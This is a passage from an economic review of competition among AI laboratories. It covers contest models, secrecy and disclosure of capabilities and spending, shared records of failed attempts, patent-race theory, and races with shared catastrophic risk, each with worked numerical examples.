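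Total spending in such a contest can greatly exceed what anyone planned for. With ten possible contestants, two enter on average and together spend about $38 million. If six happen to enter, they spend $113 million on a prize worth $100 million, even though each chose sensibly given what it knew. About 27% of the time, exactly one enters and spends $18.9 million despite having no rival. *Contests with a stochastic number of players* (Lim and Matros, 2009) shows that expected total spending always rises with the number of possible contestants and with the probability that each enters.

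Announcing the number of entrants does not change average spending in this lottery contest. A laboratory that learned it was alone would spend almost nothing, while two that learned about each other would spend $25 million each. If the contestants are equal and the probability of entry stays the same, these changes cancel out exactly. They might not cancel if the announcement came early enough for a laboratory to decide not to enter, as in the example with the $6 million attempt. Lim and Matros also find that an organiser who knows the number of entrants and can choose whether to announce it always does so in equilibrium.

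### Knowing a rival's capability and the risk of disaster

The models above measure money, but the best-known models of secrecy in AI races measure the risk of disaster, and in them development costs no money.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. How much a team minds losing is set by a number called enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

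In this model, no team sees how much safety another chooses, and the cases differ only in what teams know about capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither knows its own capability or the other's, because both choose full safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

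Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because of close races. A leader that can see a rival just behind cuts safety until the rival no longer gains by cutting its own. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak.

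The ranking can change when teams are less averse to losing. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private, 42% when they are public, and still zero when no team knows any capability.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, question the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. They add a decisiveness parameter, which sets how much a small lead raises a team's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance at a decisiveness of 6 and an 82% chance at 15. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees victory.

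Revealing capabilities then makes teams compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because cutting corners would hardly change who wins. If they turn out to be close, they cut corners to get ahead. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a team less, and teams that know they are far apart become much safer. Teams that don't know where they stand are slower to change. In one simulation with strong enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was above about 6.

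In both models, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Emery and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what teams know, since real developers probably have some idea of how to build strong AI. It is hard to see how a policy could restore that ignorance.

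Revealing ability can both reduce spending and increase danger. In the all-pay auction with independent values, it reduced average spending from $33.3 million to $27.8 million. In the equally decisive race of Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, it raised the risk of disaster from 33% to 42%. The effects can differ partly because a team in their model suffers for neglecting safety only if it wins, whereas a laboratory pays its computing bill even if it loses. Results about spending therefore can't simply be applied to safety, or vice versa.

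### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

A laboratory that wants to stop may care more about whether its rival will stop too than about the rival's ability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each advance their technology until deciding to stop for good. While either continues, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. The limit is the point where the risk is high enough that a firm would stop if it knew its rival would get no further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes beyond it.

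If news travels slowly, a firm that stops falls behind a rival that hasn't yet heard, and the danger continues in the meantime. When the delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes. In one example, racing leads to disaster after a year on average, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. The delay has to be this long because safety is worth so much in this example that even a small chance of the rival hearing in time makes stopping worthwhile. If the danger were smaller, news would have to travel faster to rule out endless racing.

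Faster news has a drawback if firms suspect that a rival might never stop, because it makes it cheaper for a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early. Early stopping returns only when news is fast enough for a firm to stop first and rely on its rival to follow.

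*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, adds a lag between building a model and releasing it. Firms may agree to advance only as fast as safety research does, but each sees only the models its rival has released. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race unseen for the length of the lag, and it keeps its lead once its rival finds out. In this analysis, a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released. That is a strong assumption for AI that a laboratory uses in its own research.

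The greater the danger from racing, the longer cheating can go undetected without undermining an agreement to go no faster than safety research. Suppose a firm racing at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. If going faster than safety research brings a 5.5% annual risk of disaster, the agreement holds only if firms detect cheating within about a year. At 7.5%, it can hold with a lag of more than six years. Below 5%, it fails however short the lag, because the two firms together expect to earn more by racing. From 10% upwards, it holds however long the lag.

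Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. A firm could do this by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the firm and track its unreleased models. In the example above, this would help most when the annual risk is between 5% and 10%.

### What mandatory disclosure of spending would do

A law could require AI laboratories to publish what they spend on each project. The United States already requires quarterly reports on lobbying, another contest in which rivals spend to win. For AI, the effect on spending would depend on when the reports came out and what else rivals could learn from them.

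| Assumption | Effect of disclosure on total spending |
| --- | --- |
| Reports appear after everyone has committed its money | None |
| Two equal contestants in a lottery contest, one after the other | None |
| Three or more equal contestants in a lottery contest, in turn | Rises |
| Unequal contestants, and the stronger one reports first | Rises |
| Unequal contestants, and the weaker one reports first | Falls |
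| All-pay auction, and reports reveal independent costs or values | Falls, but waste stays the same |
| All-pay auction, and reports reveal evidence about a prize worth the same to all | Rises |
| Reports reveal how many are competing in a lottery contest, after they have entered | No change on average |
| Reports reveal a rival's attempt before others pay a large fixed cost | Probably falls, with fewer duplicate attempts |

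The case for using disclosure to reduce waste is therefore weak unless the reports come early enough to prevent duplicate attempts, or the weaker laboratories commit their spending first. Regular reports from several similar laboratories could easily increase waste, because each would have a reason to publish a large spending figure to discourage the others. All these predictions may not hold if a laboratory can spend more after seeing its rivals' reports, since most of the models let each player spend only once.

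The effect on safety is even harder to predict, because none of the four AI models is about disclosing spending. The two on capability suggest that spending reports would be dangerous if they revealed a close and decisive race between bitter rivals, and helpful if they revealed a wide gap in a race where luck matters. The two by Fudenberg and Koh suggest that prompt reports could support an agreement to slow down, but only if spending tracked development closely. It may not, because a laboratory can spend more on computing to serve its customers while it slows its research, or speed up its research with a cheaper method while its spending stays flat.

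## Models in which no one knows whether AI can win

Nearly all the models described so far assume that somebody wins the prize. In practice, a laboratory also has to weigh the chance that AI can't win it.

### Two laboratories and one uncertain goal

Suppose laboratories A and B can each pay $20 million for one attempt at a $100 million prize, and neither sees whether the other is trying. With probability p, AI can reach the goal and every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, every attempt fails. If both laboratories succeed, they split the prize. The result is also worth $100 million to society.

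In millions of dollars, a laboratory that tries alone expects to gain 100p − 20. If both try, each expects to gain 50p − 20.

At p = 0.5, both try, because each still expects to gain $5 million when the other tries too. Their combined expected gain is $10 million, compared with $30 million from a single attempt, because the second attempt costs $20 million and can't produce anything the first doesn't.

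At p = 0.3, a laboratory that tries alone expects to gain $10 million, but if both try, each expects to lose $5 million. As in the opening example, each therefore tries at random, with a probability q that makes trying worth the same as staying out:

10(1 − q) − 5q = 0, so q = 2/3

Both try four times in nine, exactly one tries four times in nine, and nobody tries one time in nine. The average gain is zero, whereas a planner would order one attempt and gain $10 million. Duplicated attempts account for $8.9 million of the $10 million difference. The other $1.1 million comes from the times when nobody tries, though an attempt was worth making.

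An attempt is worth making once p exceeds 0.2, and both laboratories always try once p reaches 0.4. Between those points, competition wastes the entire possible gain, which rises from zero to $20 million. Above 0.4, waste stays at $20 million while the possible gain keeps growing. When AI is certain to succeed, duplication costs a quarter of the $80 million that one attempt would gain.

### Common and independent failure

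If each attempt still succeeds with probability 0.3 but the two results are instead independent, there is a 21% chance that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. The second attempt therefore adds an expected $21 million and costs $20 million. Both laboratories try, and a planner would want them to.

Common failure and independent failure are extremes, and most real attempts probably lie between them. AI may be unable to reach the goal, and even if it can, an attempt may still need luck. In every row of the table below, a single attempt has a 30% chance of success and an expected gain of $10 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

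| Chance that AI can reach the goal | Chance that an attempt succeeds if so | Value added by a second attempt | What the laboratories do | Joint gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30% | 21 | Both try | 11 |
| 60% | 50% | 15 | Both try | 5 |
| 40% | 75% | 7.5 | Each tries with probability 89% | 0 |
| 30% | 100% | 0 | Each tries with probability 67% | 0 |

The second attempt covers its cost only if the goal is at least 90% likely to be feasible. A laboratory whose agents solve 30% of a list of open problems can't tell which row it is in without also knowing whether different laboratories' attempts at the same problem tend to succeed and fail together. Laboratories with similar models and methods probably fail together, so a sponsor gains more from a second attempt that takes a different approach.

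Even independent attempts can be wasteful if each is very likely to succeed. If each has an 80% chance of success, a second attempt adds $16 million in expected value but costs $20 million. Both laboratories try anyway, because each expects to win $48 million. The second laboratory takes $32 million of that from the first laboratory's expected winnings, an effect called business stealing.

### When to give up

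Ozdenoren and Erkurt assume that attempts in their search contests are independent, so a player learns nothing from a rival's results. The same is true in *Optimal Strategies in a Sequential Contest with Failures* (Pannunzio, Shaffer and colleagues, 2026), where players know the odds of failure from the start. When failures can have a common cause, each failure makes the goal look less attainable.

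In the second row of the table, there is a 60% chance that AI can reach the goal, and if it can, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt has a 70% chance of failing, made up of 30% for bad luck and 40% for an infeasible goal. After one failure, the chance that the goal is feasible is therefore 30/70, or 43%. A second attempt then has a 21% chance of success, which is just enough to justify its cost. After a second failure, the chance that the goal is feasible drops to 27%, and a third attempt isn't worth making.

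Two attempts are wasteful in this case if made simultaneously but not if made one after the other, because the second laboratory then pays only if the first has failed.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, let laboratories spend gradually. Let p0 be the initial belief that the goal is feasible, and E the effort that all laboratories together have made without success. Effort produces successes at a rate λ if the goal is feasible, and never otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the belief is then:

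p = p0 × e^(−λE) / (p0 × e^(−λE) + 1 − p0)

The term e^(−λE) is the chance that this much effort would have failed even if the goal was feasible. It shrinks as effort accumulates, which lowers the belief that the goal is feasible.

One more unit of effort costs c and brings success at the rate p × λ. A laboratory competing for a prize w should continue as long as p × λ × w is at least c. It therefore gives up when its belief falls to:

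p = c/(λw)

A planner who values the result at v gives up when the belief falls to c/(λv).

Suppose the prize is $100 million and the goal is feasible with probability 50%. A month's work costs a laboratory $2 million and, if the goal is feasible, has about a 10% chance of success. The laboratories give up when they believe the probability that the goal is feasible has fallen to 20%, which happens after about 14 months of combined work without success. One laboratory would reach that point in 14 months, and two would reach it in seven. Either way, the chance of success is 37.5%, and the total spending if they find nothing is $28 million.

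In this model, adding competitors shortens the search without increasing total effort. The effect is less clear when laboratories can also vary their pace. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that firms cut their spending as they grow more pessimistic. At a given level of optimism, firms tend to spend more when they have more rivals, but having more rivals also changes how quickly they lose optimism.

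### When winner-takes-all rules cause too much effort

In the model of Halac and colleagues, if laboratories learn of every success immediately, a winner-takes-all contest is efficient exactly when the prize equals the result's value to society. With the figures above, the laboratories stop after 14 months of combined work. A planner would stop at the same point if the result is worth $100 million to society. If it is worth $50 million, because half the winner's gain is a loss to others, the planner would stop after four months. If it is worth $400 million, the planner would continue for 29 months, so the laboratories stop far too early.

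In the first example, the same winner's prize caused $20 million of waste even though it equalled the value to society. Each laboratory paid for its whole attempt at once, and the attempts would fail or succeed together. Here the laboratories pay by the month and stop as soon as anyone succeeds, and a month of A's work adds the same chance of success as a month of B's. Large simultaneous commitments, such as two long computing runs on the same problem, are therefore more likely to cause waste than the winner-takes-all rule alone.

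Projects with several stages are harder to judge. In Dosis and Muthoo (2019), *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, firms run a two-stage race without knowing whether the project is viable. If the product's value is low, they give up when their belief that the project is viable falls to the level at which a planner would stop, although they may experiment too much before then. If the value is high, they may stop too soon.

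### When a success stays secret

Now suppose nobody hears about a success until the contest ends. A laboratory that has found nothing may be working on a problem its rival has already solved. If the first to succeed takes everything, further work can win only if the rival hasn't already succeeded, so each laboratory gives up earlier. Some of the work it does before then is still wasted, because its rival already has the result.

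Halac and colleagues find that secrecy can increase the chance of a result if everyone who succeeds by the deadline shares the prize equally. A laboratory that can't see its rival's failures stays more optimistic that the goal is feasible. If the rival has secretly succeeded, the goal must be feasible, and half the prize is still available. Secrecy without sharing doesn't help, because a laboratory wins nothing if its rival has already succeeded. Sharing doesn't help either if successes are public, because the extra work it encourages happens after someone has already found the result.

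The table applies three rules to the same two laboratories. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and net gain is the result's expected value minus both laboratories' costs.

| Rule | Months before each gives up | Chance of a result | Average spending | Net gain if the result is worth 100 | Net gain if it is worth 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public successes, first takes all | 6.9 | 37.5% | 21.4 | 16.1 | 91.1 |
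| Secret successes, first takes all | 5.8 | 34.4% | 20.5 | 13.9 | 82.8 |
| Secret successes, equal shares | 9.2 | 42% | 30.3 | 11.7 | 95.7 |

Secrecy with sharing is best only if the result is worth more than about $200 million, twice the prize. Many scientific results may be worth that much, since their value to society can greatly exceed what a sponsor can pay. But the sponsor would have to accept that laboratories keep spending money on a problem somebody has already solved.

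In this example with two laboratories, the sponsor's secrecy holds because a laboratory that succeeds prefers to keep quiet. If it announced its success, its rival would learn that the goal is feasible but that only half the prize is left. The news that the goal is feasible would have the stronger effect, so the rival would work longer.

### What a rival's progress reveals

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) studies firms that don't know how fast research will yield results. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm learns that it is behind, but also that the project may be easier than it thought.

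For example, suppose a proof needs two steps, and both are possible or neither is. A and B work equally fast and never give up. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that the proof is possible, its chance of winning is 15%. B then announces the first step. A now knows that the proof is possible, but to win it must complete two steps before B completes one. Its chance of winning rises to 25%, because learning that the proof is possible outweighs falling behind. If A had initially thought there was a 70% chance that the proof was possible, its chance of winning would have fallen from 35% to 25%.

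A leader may therefore prefer not to announce early progress on a goal that others consider hopeless. Choi suggests that this kind of reasoning may explain why some firms shelve innovations instead of using them. Legal protection may not change this, since stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more, according to *Preemption Games with Private Information*.

### What a rival's exit reveals

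A laboratory may also learn from seeing a rival give up. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each begin with private evidence about how promising a project is. Each firm then sees only whether the other is still in the race and whether anyone has won. A firm that leaves can't return.

Each firm leaves when its expected winnings from a little more research no longer cover the cost. While its rival stays, a firm can infer that the rival's evidence is good enough to justify staying, which keeps both firms optimistic. When one leaves, the other works out how discouraging the first firm's evidence was and may leave immediately, wishing it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

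Suppose a month of research costs each firm $5 million, the prize is $100 million, and firms initially expect a success rate of 10% a month on average. Each firm first runs a secret pilot, and a slow pilot suggests a lower success rate. Firm A's pilot takes 10 months and firm B's takes 12. In one version of the model, A then plans to race for up to 17.8 months and B for up to 16.4. When B leaves at 16.4 months, A works out that B's pilot took 12 months, longer than its own, and leaves at once. If they had pooled their evidence at the start, both would have left after 14 months and saved about $24 million between them.

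The opposite error occurs when one firm's evidence is much worse than the other's. The pessimistic firm leaves early and later sees its rival carrying on, which means the rival's evidence was good. In a 2007 draft, Moscarini and Squintani found that such early exits can outweigh the survivor's curse if society is impatient for the result. Secrecy then leads to too little research, or at least research that comes too late.

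When the evidence is public, firms that differ in costs or ability almost always leave at different times. So if quite different firms abandon a project together, they may have been relying on each other's optimism. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computer programmes that Japan, the United States and Europe began in the 1980s and abandoned by the early 1990s. The example is suggestive at best, because everyone could see that the machines had failed commercially, and that could have ended the programmes without any survivor's curse.

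The model fits a data-centre project better than a theorem. A laboratory can work on a theorem in secret, so its rivals may never see it give up. Even if they do, it may return when it has a better AI model.

### Dead ends that nobody reports

In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms can secretly leave a risky line of research for a safe one. A firm that discovers the risky line is a dead end hides this so that it can work on the safe project alone while its rival continues the hopeless one. The firm would have no reason to hide the dead end if the safe project were worth nothing, but a profit of just $1 from that project is enough to make hiding worthwhile.

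Silence makes the other firm pessimistic. When a firm in this model completes its research, it knows for certain whether the project is good or a dead end, so its own lack of results so far tells it nothing. But its rival would have announced a good result and hidden a bad one. If the initial belief is p0 and the rival makes discoveries at a rate λ, then after t months without news the belief is:

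p = p0/(1 + (1 − p0)λt)

Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with figures based on the drug industry. The project has a one-in-six chance of being good, and the stronger firm makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5% a month. After 36 months without news of a discovery, the weaker firm's estimate of that chance has fallen from 17% to under 6%, and it switches to the safe project, even if the stronger firm has found nothing.

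In the simulation, firms spend an average of $499 million for each successful risky drug, compared with $382 million if they tell each other about dead ends. Even when the safe project pays only $1 more than it costs, secrecy reduces the firms' combined value by 12%. Almost all of that loss comes from repeating dead ends. Switching too early costs the firms very little, but it delays new drugs by years, and the calculation doesn't count the harm to patients.

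An AI laboratory nearly always has another use for its agents, so it has the same reason to hide a dead end. How much its rival then wastes depends on how conclusive the dead end is. A toxic compound is toxic for every company, but one laboratory's agents may prove a theorem that another's failed to prove.

### When failure means "not yet"

The models above assume that feasibility doesn't change. With AI, a goal that is infeasible this year may become feasible next year, and an attempt may also cost less by then. Both possibilities make waiting valuable, but a laboratory that waits may lose the prize to one that doesn't.

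In the first example, there is a 50% chance that this year's systems can reach the goal, and each attempt costs $20 million. Suppose next year's systems can do everything that this year's can, there is a 70% chance that they can reach the goal, and each attempt costs $10 million. A planner would make one attempt next year, for an expected gain of $60 million. Making one attempt this year, and another next year if it failed, would have an expected gain of only $45 million. Waiting is better unless a year's delay reduces the value of next year's gains by more than a third.

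The table shows A's expected gain in millions of dollars, ignoring interest. If nobody succeeds this year, both laboratories try next year.

| | B tries this year | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tries this year | 10 | 35 |
| A waits | 5 | 25 |

A and B each gain more by trying this year, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and gain $20 million together, although they would have gained $50 million if both had waited. They spend $40 million on systems that will soon be out of date, and half the time they then spend another $20 million on a second round.

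Economists call the chance to invest later a real option. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies the option to start a research project when the value of the resulting patent fluctuates. If interest is 5% a year and the patent's value has no upward trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, a firm with no rivals waits until the project is worth 1.86 times its cost. If two firms know that the first to invest will take everything, waiting loses its value, and each invests as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs.

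Rivalry can also delay research. A firm that starts first may still lose to one that starts later, because discovery depends partly on luck. A rival that sees the first firm start also has less reason to keep waiting. Each firm may therefore hold back to avoid setting off a race, and in some cases both wait longer than a firm with no rivals would. This mutual restraint is much harder to sustain when firms can start in secret, because one can then start early without provoking the other.

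Weeds's model holds the technology fixed while the value of the prize changes. An AI laboratory has an even stronger reason to wait if it expects the technology to improve steadily, but the case for waiting is weaker if progress depends on making attempts. A company that rents AI models can wait for better ones, whereas a developer may need to work on hard problems to find out what its models lack.

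### Shared records of failed attempts

One possible remedy is a public record of failed attempts. In the first example, with p = 0.5, the joint gain would rise from $10 million to $30 million if B could see the result of A's attempt before spending anything. Half of this increase comes from cases where A fails and B saves its $20 million.

A complete record would also show what nobody has tried. Suppose p = 0.3 and B thinks there is a two-thirds chance that A has already tried. If B hears nothing, it lowers its estimate of the chance that the goal is feasible to 12.5% and stays out. If the record showed that A had never tried, B's estimate would return to 30%, and an attempt would be worth making.

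When failures are independent, the record adds nothing, because B's chances are the same whether or not A has failed. The "not yet" case lies in between. In the example above, if this year's systems fail, the chance that next year's will succeed drops from 70% to 40%, but an attempt is still worthwhile. A useful record for AI would therefore state which system failed, how much computing power it used and what methods it tried. Without those details, later laboratories might give up on goals that have come within reach or ignore old failures that still matter.

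Laboratories are unlikely to publish such details without payment. Akcigit and Liu propose that when a firm reports a dead end, its rival should pay the firm through a neutral intermediary. The payments can be small. When the safe project pays $10 million more than it costs, a payment of $4.7 million to the weaker firm or $1.8 million to the stronger one is enough, and the scheme recovers $22 million of lost value. But the scheme requires proof that the dead end is real, which is a serious difficulty for AI because a laboratory can't easily prove that its agents made a competent attempt. It might even report a false failure to discourage rivals.

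Openness may not help either. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025), firms receive separate evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. If the firms are equal and the winner takes all, competition uses up the whole gain however much evidence they disclose. An earlier version, *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Mariotti and Levy, 2025), explains that firms wait for more evidence when a rival may be hiding bad news. Disclosure removes that reason to wait, so competing firms invest sooner, which cancels the benefit of disclosure. Secrecy may even be better if society especially wants to avoid failed investments.

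The two models give different results because the information arrives at different times. In Akcigit and Liu's model, both firms are already spending, and a report lets one of them stop. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, the firms are still deciding when to invest, so disclosure can lead them to invest sooner. A record is therefore more promising for long projects that laboratories can abandon midway than for a single large commitment.

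Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that a uniform disclosure rule may backfire, especially when competition is severe. They also find that a moderate subsidy works best, because some firms accept it and others don't. Funders have sometimes imposed stricter terms. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, biologists who refused to share their human genome data online would get no grant money, according to Akcigit and Liu. The sponsor of a mathematics prize could require entrants to log each attempt before starting it, which would make failures harder to hide or invent.

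## Models of innovation races, and how AI races differ from them

When two laboratories race to develop a drug, even the loser's spending has some use, because a second attempt brings forward the date when somebody is likely to succeed. Firms' spending to win an import licence lacks this benefit, since it only determines which of them gets the licence. Economists who model patent races ask whether the earlier date of invention is worth what the firms spend.

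### Paying for speed

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, set out a model in which firms buy speed. Each firm pays a sum x at the start, which gives it a success rate h(x). With a rate of 0.5 a year, a firm working alone succeeds after two years on average. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth V, and firms discount future money at a rate r. If the rivals' success rates add up to a, a firm's expected payoff is:

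V × h(x)/(h(x) + a + r) − x

This is close to the formula for a lottery contest. The addition of r accounts for the value lost while everyone waits. Writing h′(x) for the amount by which one more dollar raises the success rate, that dollar raises the firm's expected prize by:

V × h′(x) × (a + r)/(h(x) + a + r)²

A planner who ran all the laboratories would not care which one won, and would value the same dollar at only:

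V × h′(x) × r/(h(x) + a + r)²

The difference is the a in the first formula. The part of the gain that depends on r comes from having the invention sooner, while the part that depends on a comes entirely from reducing rivals' chances of winning. A firm counts both, so it spends too much.

In this example, the prize is $100 million, which equals the invention's value to society, and the interest rate is 10% a year. Each $1 million a laboratory spends adds 2.5 percentage points to its yearly success rate. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

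| Laboratories | Spending by each | Total spending | Average wait | Net gain to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 30 months | 64 |
| 2 | 24.9 | 49.7 | 9.7 months | 42.8 |
| 5 | 15.4 | 77 | 6.2 months | 18.1 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 86.4 | 5.6 months | 9.1 |

A planner would spend $16 million. Competition between two laboratories adds $33.7 million to that spending and brings the invention forward by 20 months, but the earlier arrival is worth only $12.5 million. The last dollar each laboratory spends is worth 14 cents to society, and the other 86 cents of its return come out of the rival's expected winnings.

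Loury found a second source of waste. If a research programme must reach a certain size before it becomes efficient, too many firms enter the race, and they keep entering until no profit is left.

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption in Loury's model, so that a firm pays some of its costs continuously until somebody succeeds. Each firm then spends more when more rivals join, whereas in Loury's model it spends less. A rival may end the race sooner, and the firm's continuing payments would end with it, so an expensive programme costs less in total than it would if the firm were alone.

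Suppose $1 million a year buys a success rate of 10% a year, and quadrupling the spending doubles the rate. With the same prize and interest rate as before, one laboratory alone spends $5.4 million a year, two spend $12.9 million each and five spend $20 million each. A planner who ran two laboratories would have each spend $3.2 million a year. Firms overspend under both Loury's assumption, which suits a company that builds a data centre before it starts, and Lee and Wilde's, which suits one that rents computing power by the month.

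In the model of Halac and colleagues, contests could be efficient because working faster didn't raise the cost of a month's work, but here a laboratory that doubles its speed pays four times as much per month.

### The private gain from knowing first

Some of the reward for being first has nothing to do with making an invention available sooner. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) considered people who can learn something before everyone else does. A trader who hears about a failed harvest a week early can buy $1 million worth of wheat before the price rises by 30%, and so make $300,000. The sellers lose the same amount, and no extra wheat is produced. The trader would pay up to $300,000 for the early news, even though it is worth nothing to a community that can't do anything about the harvest.

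Inventors can profit in the same way. Hirshleifer's example was Eli Whitney, who earned little from his cotton gin patent but could have bet on how the machine would change the price of cotton land. An inventor's private gain can therefore exceed the invention's value to society. Similarly, the credit for a proof that another team would have published a month later is largely a private gain without a matching benefit to society.

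### Why a lead makes the follower slow down

In Loury's model, no firm can pull ahead, because a firm's past work doesn't affect its current chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is hardly a race. In their model, experience accumulates, and two firms can't both make a profit if they race to the end. A tiny head start is then enough to drive the follower out, because the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit at that point, so it does better to quit at once.

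The follower stays in the race only if it has a chance of taking the lead. It may have one if the work has several stages, because a lucky breakthrough can put it a stage ahead. It may also have one if the leader sees its progress only after a delay, because the follower can then catch up before the leader responds. As the delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes decisive. Secrecy can therefore keep a second laboratory spending when it would have given up if the leader could see its progress immediately.

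*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that a leader works harder than a follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) found the same pattern in a race with two stages. If each stage has the same figures as the Lee and Wilde example, two laboratories spend $2.9 million a year each until one finishes the first stage. The leader then raises its spending to $7 million a year, while the follower cuts back to $1.5 million. If the follower catches up, both spend $12.9 million.

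Laboratories in such a race spend the most when they are tied near the end. A clear lead reduces spending, as it does in a contest for a fixed prize, but it also means that one laboratory makes most of the progress.

### The case that firms invest too little

The results on overspending assume that the winner's prize equals the invention's value to society. The prize is usually far smaller, because users gain whenever they would have paid more than the price, and competitors copy the idea or build on it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948.

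In the Loury example, two laboratories competing for a $100 million prize spend too little if the invention is worth more than about $720 million to society, or about seven times the prize. If innovators keep only 2.2% of an invention's value to society, that value is about 45 times what the winner collects, and even five laboratories would spend too little.

In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published the best-known measurement of how one firm's research affects other firms, using data on American firms from the 1980s and 1990s. A firm can learn from another firm's research, but it can also lose customers because of it. To separate these effects, the economists used patents to measure how similar two firms' technologies were, and sales to measure how much those firms competed for the same customers. Firms gained from the research of others with similar technology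 and lost from the research of their product-market rivals, but the gains were much larger. An additional dollar of research returned about 21% a year to the firm that spent it and about 55% to society.

Charles Jones and John Williams reached a similar conclusion in 2000 using a model of economic growth that includes four effects. Two make firms invest too little, because innovators don't capture all the benefits their work brings to users and because later researchers build on that work. The other two make firms invest too much, because new products take profits from old ones and because researchers duplicate one another's work. For most plausible parameter values, the economy in the model did too little research. The exceptions combined heavy duplication with high interest rates.

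These figures are strong evidence about ordinary research, but weaker evidence about a race in which only the first to finish counts. The 55% is an average over many firms that weren't pursuing the same invention, and duplication is probably worst when firms are. *Dynamic Urn-Ball Discovery* (Luttmer, 2021) describes undiscovered products as a commons that can attract too many attempts at discovery. Each attempt leaves less for others to find. In the estimates for AI firms mentioned earlier, the benefits to others also exceed the losses from business stealing, but those estimates leave out any risk of catastrophe.

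### Racing when the prize has negative value

When a drug project fails, the company loses its investment, but in several recent models of AI races, a laboratory that wins with an unsafe system can also ruin its rivals and everyone else.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race when the market is larger than a critical size, even though AGI has negative expected value. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they shift resources towards speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Asked why firms would still race, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "Because other firms are racing." A firm suffers from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

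Giving firms more resources reduces the risk if the market is below the critical size, because firms put enough of them into safety, but raises it in larger markets, where firms spend them mainly on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the payoffs from leading and following in an AGI race. Let V be the value of safe AGI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and D each side's loss in a disaster. If coming second is worth nothing, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for both, so leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

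Suppose safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the leader, deployment costs $20 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side $400 billion. The leader expects to lose $20 billion and the follower $80 billion. A side that expects its rival to deploy will therefore try to deploy first.

It would do so for any prize above $25 billion. But the leader makes money on average only if the prize is above $125 billion, and a planner who counted both sides' losses would require a prize of $225 billion. Tan calls the range from $25 billion to $125 billion the "suicide region". A larger potential disaster widens this range without making either side more careful.

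The problem gets worse when a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the leader thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra $40 billion to it. It would then deploy even a worthless system to stop the rival from deploying.

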